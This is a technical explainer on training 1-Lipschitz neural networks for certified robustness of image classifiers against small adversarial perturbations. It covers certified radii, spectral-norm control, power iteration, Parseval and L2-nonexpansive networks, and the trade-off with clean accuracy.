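# Training 1-Lipschitz networks for certified robustness: spectral-norm control, distillation and the cost in accuracy

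## What a 1-Lipschitz network guarantees

The outputs of a 1-Lipschitz neural network never change by more than its input does. In image classification, where most of the research has been done, this property gives a guarantee against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to make a classifier answer wrongly. The network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Because the scores can change only as much as the image does, the gap between the top two scores determines a distance within which no change to the image can alter the prediction. Computing that distance takes one evaluation of the network and a division. However, networks trained under the constraint have usually classified fewer unperturbed images correctly than networks trained without it, and researchers have disagreed about whether the constraint itself is the cause.

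### Attacks and proofs

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, and they found a barely visible one for every network and every image they tried. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white) reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

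A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. Here the attacker may add to the image $x$ any perturbation $\delta$ whose $\ell_2$ length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most some radius $\varepsilon$. Two radii recur in the literature, 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 (about 0.141) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) uses both. Image files store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). A radius of 36/255 lets the attacker change one value by 36 levels, or all of them by about two thirds of a level. The MNIST radius is much larger and lets the attacker turn two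 pixels from black to white, or shift every pixel by about 14 levels.

One way to test a classifier under this threat model is to attack it and count the images it still classifies correctly, but a better attack may later lower that count. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many of the defences in papers accepted at one leading conference in 2018 proved inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images that an attack generates during training, has held up better. It gives no guarantee either, because the training procedure only approximates the worst perturbation and the evaluation still depends on known attacks. A proof has to cover every perturbation within the radius, including those that known attacks miss.

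### Deriving the certificate

Write $F(x)$ for the list of scores, or logits, that the network produces for the image $x$. The Lipschitz constant of $F$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a distance, and a 1-Lipschitz network is one with $L \le 1$.

Suppose the correct class is $y$. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

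$$M(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x).$$

A positive margin means that the network classifies the image correctly. Now let the attacker add $\delta$, and pick any rival class $j$. The score of $y$ changes by some amount $a$ and the score of $j$ by some amount $b$, so the lead of $y$ over $j$, which was at least $M(x)$, changes by $a-b$. These two changes are two entries of the vector $F(x+\delta)-F(x)$, and the Lipschitz condition limits the length of the whole vector. Hence

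$$a^2+b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

With a fixed budget for $a^2+b^2$, the attacker does most damage by splitting it evenly, pushing $y$ down and $j$ up by $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{2}$ each. The lead then shrinks by twice that amount, which is $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$, and no perturbation of the same length can shrink it further. Class $y$ therefore stays ahead of $j$ as long as $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2 < M(x)$. The argument works for any rival, so it works for all of them at once, and the certified radius is

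$$r(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The denominator contains $\sqrt{2}$ because the lead of $y$ over $j$ depends on two scores, which cannot both move by the full $L\|\delta\|_2$ at once. A cruder argument that let them do so would put 2 there instead. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives the same factor in one line. The lead is the dot product of $F(x)$ with a vector that has $+1$ in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length $\sqrt{2}$. The paper also gives the factor when the $\ell_p$ norm measures distance for both images and scores. It is $2^{1-1/p}$, which rises to 2 when distance means the largest change to any single value.

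Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a variant for networks that end in an ordinary matrix layer, and they used it for their own measurements. If $w_i$ is the row of that matrix for class $i$, and $L_{\mathrm{sub}}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the matrix, then $L_{\mathrm{sub}}\|w_y-w_j\|_2$ can replace $\sqrt{2}\,L$ for each rival class $j$. This helps when two classes have similar rows, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together.

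A margin can only be interpreted together with the Lipschitz constant $L$. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and $L$ by ten, so the certified radius doesn't change. This radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input. It equals that distance only if some perturbation moves the two scores towards each other at the maximum rate $L$ allows until they meet.

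### A worked example

For a network with $L = 1$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, an image with a margin of 0.30 has a certified radius of $0.30/1.414$, or 0.21. This is larger than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 (0.141), which needs a margin of 0.20, but smaller than 108/255 (0.424), a harder radius in common use, which needs a margin of 0.60.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at a radius $\varepsilon$ is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. The table shows both for an invented test set of five images, again with $L = 1$.

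| Margin | Certified radius | Counts as clean-correct | Counts at 36/255 | Counts at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.15 | 0.11 | yes | no | no |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | yes | no | no |
| −0.40 | misclassified | no | no | no |
| **Accuracy** | | **80%** | **40%** | **20%** |

Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. It falls as the radius grows, so a certified accuracy figure cannot be interpreted without its radius.

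The certified radius also depends on the units of the input. Many training pipelines preprocess images by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't change distances, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies them by 4. The preprocessing step then has a Lipschitz constant of 4, and combining it with a 1-Lipschitz network gives a system with a constant of up to 4. A margin of 0.30 then certifies a radius of 0.053 in the original pixel units, which is too small to certify robustness at 36/255. If the three colour channels have different standard deviations, the smallest one sets the constant of the preprocessing step. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each feature by its measured standard deviation, has a similar effect inside the network. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of such a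 layer is its largest rescaling factor.

On real data, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within a given radius lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The larger 1-Lipschitz convolutional network that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached a clean accuracy of 72.16% and a certified accuracy of 58.26% at a radius of 36/255. Its accuracy was 64.12% under projected gradient descent, a standard attack that alters the image step by step to push the network towards a wrong answer. The paper reports the attack results without restating the radius, but if it was again 36/255, the true share is between 58.26% and 64.12%. Each image in that gap is either safe but not covered by the proof or vulnerable but missed by the attack, and we can't tell which from these two figures alone.

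### Stable does not mean correct

At deployment, the system can compute a radius without knowing the correct label by using the top class's lead over the runner-up, but that radius carries no information about whether the top class is correct. Suppose the correct class for the last image in the table came second, 0.40 behind the winner. The wrong prediction would then have a certified radius of 0.28, larger than the radius of the second image, which the network classifies correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, notes that a certificate proves a prediction stable, not correct. In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer is useless, even though no perturbation can change its prediction.

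The guarantee also covers only the changes that the threat model allows. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one per cent of the full range is a perturbation of ell-2 length 0.55, which exceeds even the radius of 108/255. A person would hardly notice the change, but a certificate at that radius does not cover it. An ell-2 certificate guarantees the same label only within a short distance in pixel space, not for all images that look alike.

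### From layers to the whole network

All of this presupposes a known value of $L$. The usual way to get one is to work layer by layer. If one function $f$ feeds into another function $g$, then

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(x'))\|_2 \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\|x-x'\|_2,$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}$ stands for the Lipschitz constant. Constants multiply under composition, at worst.

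A linear layer computes $Wx+b$. The offset $b$ cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so only the matrix $W$ counts, and the most that it can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, or spectral norm, written $\|W\|_2$. (The singular values of a matrix are its stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions; software usually estimates the largest by applying the matrix over and over.) Convolutions are linear too, and the same holds for them once one treats the whole operation as a single large matrix. Between the linear layers sit activation functions, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. For a network with $K$ linear layers and activations of this kind, the result is the product bound:

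$$\mathrm{Lip}(F) \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|_2.$$

If every layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so is their product, which is how most 1-Lipschitz networks get their guarantee. For other networks, the product is often far above the true constant, because it is computed as if every layer stretched most in the same direction. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, together they leave the input unchanged. Their true constant is 1, but the product bound is 4. Overestimating $L$ makes the certified radius smaller than it need be but leaves the proof valid, whereas underestimating it would make the certificate false.

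Skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, need a different rule. When two functions are added, their Lipschitz bounds add too, so a block of the form $x+g(x)$ has a constant of at most $1+\mathrm{Lip}(g)$. Even with a 1-Lipschitz branch $g$, the bound for the block is 2, and it doubles with every further block. Attention layers, the core of transformer networks, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form, because their sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

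### Why an ordinary network gets almost no certificate

Every feed-forward network built from the standard layers, attention aside, has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the formula also applies to networks that weren't designed for it. In practice, the radius it gives them is close to zero. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, and these ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 790,000, and with a constant that large, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds rule them out.

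A small certified radius can come from a loose Lipschitz bound or from the network itself, and the share due to each varies from case to case. For a small convolutional network trained on MNIST in the usual way, Tsuzuku and colleagues measured a median certified radius of 0.012. The median perturbation that an attack needed to change the prediction was 0.97, about 80 times as large. Most of that gap came from the bound on the Lipschitz constant, which was far above the steepest slopes they could find in the network.

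If a network's output really does change steeply, a better bound on its Lipschitz constant will not give it a large certified radius. Brau and colleagues compare a ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer network with skip connections, with a 1-Lipschitz model around a single CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, which would certify a radius of 7.2 if its Lipschitz constant were 1. Instead, the margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07, which implies a constant of at least 100. Because a wrong answer lies that close, no valid certificate for this image could exceed 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz model has a margin of only 0.34, which certifies a radius of about 0.24. Its margin is thirty times smaller than the ResNet-56's, but its prediction holds over more than three times the distance. One image cannot show how typical these values are, but it does show why a large margin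 from an ordinary network is not evidence of robustness.

A useful certificate requires a small, known Lipschitz constant and margins that are large relative to it. The constant has to come from the network's design or training. The margins have to come from training too, since a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins yields certificates that are valid but cover too small a radius to be useful.

### Other routes to a guarantee

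Lipschitz bounds are one of three main ways to certify a classifier. Formal verification expresses a trained network and a perturbation radius as a system of constraints, then uses a solver to check whether any allowed perturbation changes the prediction. For ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete and the running time can grow explosively with network size, so current verifiers mostly solve a relaxed version that sometimes returns no answer. Randomised smoothing works with any base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, takes a majority vote over the predictions and derives a radius from the size of the majority. That guarantee holds only with high probability, and each prediction requires one evaluation per noisy copy. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs one evaluation, but the network has to be built or trained for it. In 2019, Li and colleagues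 claimed the best results only among deterministic methods and noted that probabilistic methods, which include smoothing, had much higher results.

### Distillation

Some of the attempts to win back accuracy use distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to match the outputs of another that has already been trained, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its standard form in 2015. Let $z_t$ and $z_s$ be the logits of teacher and student for the same image. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ greater than 1 beforehand makes the probabilities softer, so that the teacher's view of the wrong classes (a cat looks more like a dog than like a lorry) becomes visible to the student. The usual loss is

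$$\ell = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\ \mathrm{softmax}(z_s)\big) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_t/\tau)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_s/\tau)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which penalises a low probability for the true label $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms, and the factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. The student's certificates depend only on its own Lipschitz constant and margins, so a teacher with no useful certificate can still train a student that has one.

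## Spectral-norm penalties and the first certificates, 2013 to 2018

Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the layer norms of AlexNet to explain how a barely visible change to an image could grow into a large change in the scores. They suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training as a remedy, but ran no experiment with it. Several groups tried versions of the idea in 2017 and 2018. Most of them first aimed for better test accuracy or steadier training, and certificates came later.

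### The spectral-norm penalty

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added the squared spectral norm of every layer to the training loss:

$$\text{classification loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k}\sigma_1(W_k)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_1(W)$ is the largest singular value of $W$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They expected a network to do better on new images if it reacted less to changes in its input, and they ran no adversarial attacks. A mild penalty can raise clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network, which is a plain stack of convolutional layers, reached 90.4% test accuracy with the penalty and 89.8% without it. With much larger training batches, the figures were 88.5% and 85.8%.

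Training with this penalty requires the derivative of the spectral norm. Let $v_1$ be the unit vector that $W$ stretches most and $u_1$ the unit vector along $Wv_1$, so that $\sigma_1 = u_1^\top W v_1$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \sigma_1}{\partial W} = u_1v_1^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial W}\,\frac{\sigma_1^2}{2} = \sigma_1u_1v_1^\top.$$

A change in $W$ also changes $u_1$ and $v_1$. But these vectors maximise $u^\top W v$ over all unit vectors, so small changes in them have no first-order effect, and only the explicit $W$ contributes to the gradient. The formula fails when the two largest singular values are equal. Yoshida and Miyato disregard that case because rounding errors prevent an exact tie.

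### Power iteration

Computing all the singular values of every layer at every training step would be too slow. Power iteration finds only the largest. It starts from a random unit vector $v$ and repeats two operations:

1. Compute $Wv$. Its length is the current estimate of $\sigma_1$, and dividing by that length gives $u$.
2. Compute $W^\top u$ and divide it by its length to get the next $v$.

Each round multiplies $v$ by $W^\top W$, apart from the rescaling. That multiplies the part of $v$ along $v_1$ by $\sigma_1^2$ and the part along the second singular direction by only $\sigma_2^2$, so $v$ turns towards $v_1$. Take the matrix

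$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are 1.8 and 0.2, so the singular values of $W$ are their square roots, 1.3416 and 0.4472. Starting from $v = (1, 0)$, the first round gives $u = Wv = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Then $W^\top u = (1, 0.8)$, and dividing this vector by its length, 1.281, gives $v$ for the second round.

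| Round | $v$ | $Wv$ | Estimate of $\sigma_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.600, 0.800) | 1.0000 |
| 2 | (0.781, 0.625) | (0.469, 1.249) | 1.3344 |
| 3 | (0.716, 0.698) | (0.429, 1.271) | 1.3415 |

Each round shrinks the unwanted part of $v$, relative to the rest, by a factor of $(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^2 = 9$. Convergence is much slower when the two largest singular values are close together. Every estimate is at or below the true value, because the matrix stretches no unit vector by more than $\sigma_1$. Stopping early therefore makes a certified radius too large. Later work examined this error in detail. Yoshida and Miyato needed only one round per update during training, since the weights change little between updates and each round can start from the previous $v$.

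For the example matrix, the gradient of the penalty is

$$\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.3 & 0.3\\ 0.9 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting a tenth of this from $W$ lowers the larger singular value by a tenth, to 1.207, and leaves the smaller one at 0.447. Weight decay, the common penalty on the sum of squared weights, would shrink both. Yoshida and Miyato argue that shrinking both loses useful information about the input, whereas their penalty acts only on the most sensitive direction.

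### Parseval networks and Björck's step

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, aimed to bring all the singular values close to 1. Their penalty on a weight matrix is

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ denotes the sum of squared entries. It is zero when the columns of $W$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A matrix with more columns than rows can't achieve that, and for such a matrix the penalty is smallest when the rows have this property instead. After each ordinary training update, Cisse and colleagues applied a second one:

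$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta WW^\top W.$$

This is a gradient step on the penalty. The gradient of $R$ is $2\beta(WW^\top W - W)$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$W \leftarrow (1+2\eta\beta)W - 2\eta\beta\,WW^\top W,$$

which matches their update when $\eta = 1/2$. (The paper prints the gradient without the factor 2 and takes a step of size 1, with the same result.) If the step size satisfies $2\eta\beta = 1/2$, the update becomes

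$$W \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}W - \tfrac{1}{2}WW^\top W.$$

This is one step of Björck orthogonalisation, a method from numerical analysis that converges to the orthogonal matrix nearest to $W$ if the singular values start between 0 and $\sqrt{3}$. The product $WW^\top W$ has the same singular directions as $W$, with each singular value cubed, so the step turns a singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. Four steps take the singular values of the example matrix from (1.342, 0.447) to (0.805, 0.626), (0.947, 0.816), (0.996, 0.953) and finally (1.000, 0.997).

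Parseval networks used much smaller steps. For CIFAR-10, Cisse and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0003, less than a thousandth of Björck's 1/2. One such step would reduce the larger singular value only from 1.3416 to 1.3413. Tens of thousands of these steps add up, but the classification loss also changes the weights at every update. The singular values ended up tightly clustered around 1 but were not held exactly there.

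A Parseval network also replaces the sum in each skip connection with a weighted average of the block's input and output. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the average is 1-Lipschitz if both branches are.

### Spectral normalisation

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divided the weights by their norm:

$$\bar W = \frac{W}{\sigma_1(W)}.$$

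A generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. "Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" limits the discriminator's Lipschitz constant to stabilise this training. If every linear layer uses its normalised weight matrix $\bar W$ and every activation is 1-Lipschitz, the product bound is 1 throughout training.

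The gradient has to pass through the division. If $G$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to $\bar W$, then the gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1}\left(G - \langle G,\bar W\rangle\,u_1v_1^\top\right),$$

where $\langle G,\bar W\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The second term has the same form as the gradient of the spectral-norm penalty, but its strength depends on the current data, whereas the penalty has a fixed $\lambda$. Miyato and colleagues stress a further difference, that the penalty makes no attempt to set the norm to a chosen value.

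The table compares the methods on the example matrix. For each of the two penalties, it shows a single step that removes a tenth of what that penalty shrinks.

| Operation | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.342 | 0.447 |
| Weight decay | 1.207 | 0.402 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 1.207 | 0.447 |
| One Björck step | 0.805 | 0.626 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1.000 | 0.333 |

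Spectral normalisation preserves the ratio of the singular values, which here is three to one. A difference between two images that falls along the weaker direction shrinks to a third of its size in one layer, and to less than a hundredth if this happens in five consecutive layers. This shrinkage, which orthogonal layers avoid, leaves less room for large margins.

### The norm of a convolution

For a convolutional layer, the early methods reshaped the kernel, the block of weights that slides over the image, into a small matrix with one row per output channel, and computed the norm of that matrix. The matrix maps one patch of the image to the outputs at one position. The convolution applies it to many overlapping patches, so one input value can affect outputs at several positions, and the norm of the small matrix does not account for this.

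The one-dimensional kernels $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ show the difference. Reshaped into a matrix, each is a single row with Euclidean norm 1, so its spectral norm is also 1. The first kernel copies the signal, so its convolution has norm 1 too. The second turns a long run of ones into a run of $\sqrt{3}$s, stretching the signal by a factor of about 1.73.

In general, Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that

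$$\|W'\|_2 \le \|\mathrm{Conv}\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|W'\|_2,$$

where $W'$ is the reshaped kernel and $n$ is the largest number of patches that can share one input value. For a 3-by-3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, $n$ is 9. A layer whose reshaped kernel has norm 1 can thus stretch distances by up to 3, and the resulting bound for ten such layers is about 59,000. Miyato and colleagues used the reshaped kernel and noted that the true norm differs from its norm only by a predefined constant. The two kernels above show that the ratio depends on the weights and that only its upper limit is known in advance. Spectral normalisation in this form does not make a convolutional layer 1-Lipschitz.

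One remedy is to divide by the worst-case factor, as Cisse and colleagues did when they scaled the output of a one-dimensional kernel of width $2k+1$ by $1/\sqrt{2k+1}$. The bound is then valid but often too cautious. For example, the kernel $(0, 1, 0)$, which copies its input, now shrinks every signal by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ even though it was already 1-Lipschitz.

Two other methods find the norm of the convolution itself. Szegedy and colleagues had already given a formula based on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. A convolution multiplies each frequency component by a small matrix, and its norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. For $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ the maximum is $\sqrt{3}$, at frequency zero, while $(0, 1, 0)$ gives 1 at every frequency. Tsuzuku and colleagues ran power iteration on the whole convolution. They obtained the product $W^\top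 W v$ by differentiating $\tfrac12\|Wv\|_2^2$ with respect to $v$, which ordinary training software does automatically. The same code works for any linear layer, including a convolution followed by batch normalisation, and adds about as much computation as one extra image per batch.

### Norm control alone under attack

Of the three methods that control only norms, Parseval networks alone were introduced with a robustness test. Cisse and colleagues trained a 28-layer Parseval network on CIFAR-10, using a wide residual architecture, which has skip connections and many channels per layer. Its clean accuracy was 96.28%, against 95.63% for the same architecture with standard training. They then attacked both networks with a single gradient step. When the perturbation's norm was about 1% of the image's, the Parseval network kept 81.76% accuracy and the standard one 76.62%. At about 2.2%, they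 kept 69.10% and 67.21%, well below the 84.87% of a standard network with adversarial training.

None of these numbers is a guarantee, and a one-step attack is weak. The network that reached 96.28% was also not 1-Lipschitz. Its last layer had only weight decay, and Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that Cisse and colleagues kept batch normalisation in their networks but ignored its rescaling, which can undo the control of the weights.

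Tsuzuku and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger attack, the iterative method of Carlini and Wagner, on house-number photographs from the SVHN dataset. All the models were wide residual networks with 16 layers. The last column gives the results for their method, Lipschitz-margin training.

| Accuracy | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral-norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
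|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.31% | 98.30% | 98.27% | 96.38% |
| Attacked, radius 0.2 | 72.38% | 71.35% | 73.66% | 86.90% |
| Attacked, radius 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% | 20.35% | 55.11% |
| Attacked, radius 1.0 | 2.02% | 0.94% | 1.39% | 17.69% |

The Parseval network and the spectral-norm penalty did no better overall than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute their own method's advantage to including batch normalisation in the bound and also training the margins.

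### Lipschitz-margin training

The method builds the certificate into the loss. For an image of class $y$, the network computes its scores and the current product bound $L$. Training then gives every wrong class a head start before applying the usual classification loss:

$$F_j(x) \leftarrow F_j(x) + \sqrt{2}\,c\,L \qquad \text{for all } j \ne y.$$

The correct class now scores highest only if its original margin exceeds $\sqrt{2}\,cL$, which is the condition for a certified radius above $c$. Because this threshold grows with $L$, the network can't meet the condition by inflating its scores. The gradient also flows through $L$, so training can lower the norms wherever that helps most.

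The user chooses $c$. If it is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives the same scores for every image. To keep training stable, Tsuzuku and colleagues raised $c$ gradually over the first five epochs (passes through the training data) and never let the head start exceed the lead the correct class already had.

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 channels, followed by a hidden layer of 100 units and an output layer. Lipschitz-margin training raised its median certified radius, within which no perturbation can change the prediction, from 0.012 to 1.02. The new radius exceeds the median size of the perturbations that fooled the ordinarily trained network. The paper doesn't report the new network's clean accuracy, so any loss of accuracy on MNIST is unknown, and it includes no CIFAR-10 experiment.

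Part of the improvement came from a tighter bound. In the ordinary network, $L$ was about 40 times the steepest slope found, but after Lipschitz-margin training the ratio was only 1.42. The looseness of a product bound therefore depends on the weights as well as the architecture, and training can find weights that make the bound nearly accurate when the loss depends on it.

The larger SVHN network gained much less. Its median certified radius was 0.029, at a clean accuracy of 96.38%. A modified version with a stricter $c$ had a median above 0.08, but its accuracy fell to 86%.

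### L2-nonexpansive networks

Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, combined exact control of the norm with a loss that rewards margins and with layers that preserve distances. They replaced the spectral norm with an upper bound that needs no iteration. For a matrix $M$, let $r(M)$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Then

$$\sigma_1(W)^2 \le b(W) = \min\{r(W^\top W),\, r(WW^\top)\},$$

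and a layer with weights $W/\sqrt{b(W)}$ is 1-Lipschitz. For the example matrix $b(W)$ is 1.8, exactly $\sigma_1^2$, but in general it is larger. Power iteration errs by underestimating the norm, whereas this bound errs on the safe side and may shrink a layer more than necessary. For convolutions, Qian and Wegman also divided by the worst-case overlap factor.

They built the classifier so that each class score is a separate 1-Lipschitz function, with all layers shared except the last. Two scores can each change by as much as the length of the perturbation, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$. They accepted the larger divisor because they found large margins easier to reach this way.

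Their choice of layers follows from an inequality. If a network classifies two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ of different classes correctly, then

$$M(x_1)+M(x_2) \le \sqrt{2}\,\|F(x_1)-F(x_2)\|_2.$$

Large margins thus require the network to keep images of different classes apart. An ordinary ReLU loses the distances between negative numbers, so Qian and Wegman used a two-sided version that outputs both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. They also replaced max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window, with the $\ell_2$ norm of all the values in the window.

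The loss has two cross-entropy terms, which multiply the scores by adjustable factors during training only, because the scores of such a network are small. A third term rewards margins directly:

$$\frac{1}{z}\,\mathrm{mean}\,\log\big(1-\mathrm{softmax}(zF(x))_y\big).$$

As the constant $z$ grows, this approaches minus the margin for a correctly classified image and zero for a misclassified one.

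The MNIST network had 22 layers. The table gives results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 after the longest attacks. The adversarially trained networks come from an earlier paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who trained them against a different threat model, which limits the change to each pixel. Only the last column gives guarantees. It contains certified accuracies that Li and colleagues computed a year later from the published CIFAR-10 models.

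| Network | MNIST clean | MNIST attacked, radius 3 | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked, radius 1.5 | CIFAR-10 certified, radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 95.0% | 0% | – |
| Adversarially trained | 98.5% | 7.6% | 87.1% | 8.7% | – |
| L2-nonexpansive | 98.7% | 20.1% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.46% |
| L2-nonexpansive with adversarial training | 98.2% | 24.4% | 77.2% | 20.4% | 31.41% |

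The L2-nonexpansive network lost 0.4 percentage points of clean accuracy on MNIST and almost 16 on CIFAR-10. Under attack on MNIST, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 91.7% after 100 iterations to 7.6% after a million, while the L2-nonexpansive network's accuracy stopped falling at 20.1% after 10,000. Qian and Wegman attribute this plateau to the guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the attack radius of 3, which would need a margin of 6. The largest margin among the test digits they display is 5.1, which certifies a radius of 2.55. The average margins were 2.8 on MNIST and 0.34 on CIFAR-10, equivalent to radii of 1.4 and 0.17.

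Adversarial training doubled the CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at radius 1.5 but lowered the certified accuracy at 36/255 by 13 points. Qian and Wegman suspected that it makes the network flatter around the training images. On MNIST they measured an average local slope of 1.05 without adversarial training and 0.83 with it. A certificate based on a global bound does not account for this local flatness. Li and colleagues note that the models were built to withstand attacks at larger radii, not to be certified. Under Li and colleagues' own attack, both models kept about 72% accuracy.

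Removing only the limit on the weights from the MNIST network raised clean accuracy to 99.4% and the average margin to 68.3, but reduced accuracy under attack to zero. Removing only the margin term from the loss gave 99.2% clean accuracy and 8.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 20.3% for the full method under the same shorter attack. Adjusting the margin term's weight traded clean accuracy for accuracy under attack, and one setting gave 97.9% clean accuracy and 24.7% under attack.

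Qian and Wegman left open whether this trade-off is unavoidable, but they proposed a mechanism. They gave half of the MNIST training images random labels, so similar images often had different labels. A 1-Lipschitz network can fit two such images only with small margins. When the loss put little weight on margins, the network fitted 98.7% of the training labels and reached 79.0% accuracy on the test set. When the loss put more weight on margins, the network fitted only 59.8% of the training labels but reached 96.0% test accuracy. They suspected that on clean data, too, the network leaves some hard images misclassified to gain margin on the rest.

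### What a penalty leaves undone

A penalty lowers the spectral norm without fixing it at 1. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified images grow, so minimising it pushes the weights up throughout training. The norm settles where this pressure balances the penalty, at a point that depends on $\lambda$, the data and the architecture. Small excesses multiply across layers, so if each of ten layers ends with a norm of 1.1, the product is 2.59, and a certificate computed with $L = 1$ would overstate every radius by that factor.

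To certify such a network, one must compute the norms after training and use their product as $L$. The estimates must not be too low, so Tsuzuku and colleagues derived a correction for unfinished power iteration. With 128 random starts, the correction has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing.

Alternatively, one can rescale a ReLU network by dividing each weight matrix $W_k$ by its norm and each offset $b_k$ by the product of the norms up to that layer. All the scores shrink by the same factor, so the predictions stay the same. The product bound becomes 1, but the margins shrink in proportion, so the certified radii don't change. Dividing only the weights changes the network's function by more than a constant factor, and the network may then need more training.

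Qian and Wegman found it best to begin training with a penalty on the amount by which each layer exceeded the bound, because this allowed larger learning rates. Close to convergence they switched to rescaling, replacing $W$ with $W/\sqrt{b(W)}$, so that training finished under the exact constraint.

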